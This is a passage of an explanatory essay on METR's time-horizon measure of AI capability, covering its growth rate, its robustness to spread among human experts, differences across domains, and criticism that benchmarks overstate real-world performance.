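METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, avoids part of this problem by measuring the difficulty of tasks in human working time, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

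A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model can work on its own. Nor does the model have an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

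We can roughly compare this rate with the differences among the people METR tested. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that an error as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A fairly slow expert would then take about 2.3² = 5.3 times as long as a fairly fast one. At the current rate, the horizon grows by that factor in about nine months, so the range among these experts is small compared with the speed of progress. However, they are all skilled professionals and so cover only a small part of the human range.

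The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the reanalysis, so the trend is more reliable than the horizons. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger experts, the true doubling time could be different, but this possible bias remains untested.

Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

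Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He compared time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete) extrapolated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam took the extrapolated horizons from estimates based on a general index of AI capability, not from direct measurements by METR. But METR also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

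### When a bad argument has a true conclusion

The conclusion of a bad argument may still be true for some other reason. The owner of the rocket cars has no good reason to expect the home-made car to speed up soon, but the car may still speed up if a friend arrives with a spare rocket engine.

The time AI takes to cross the human range is the width of the range divided by the rate of progress:

*T* = *W*/*r*.

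On the thin-band argument, *W* is small because brains are alike. But the fast crossings in mathematics and software could instead come from a large *r*. Developers have spent heavily on both fields, and they can train models there by rewarding answers that a computer has checked. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. If the fast crossings came from a larger *r*, AI may not cross the range as fast in fields without heavy spending and easily checked answers.

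Measuring how long AI takes to cross the human range in many kinds of work would give better evidence for the general claim. Researchers would have to choose the kinds of work before knowing the results, and include jobs where success is slow or hard to judge. They would also need to define the bottom and top of the human range the same way each time, and record how much computing and research went into each crossing, since AI crosses the same range in fewer years when developers spend more on it.

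METR has begun testing models on tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The general claim will gain support if models go from designing useless tests to designing better ones than METR's staff within a few months, and lose support if they spend years producing tests about as good as a junior researcher's.
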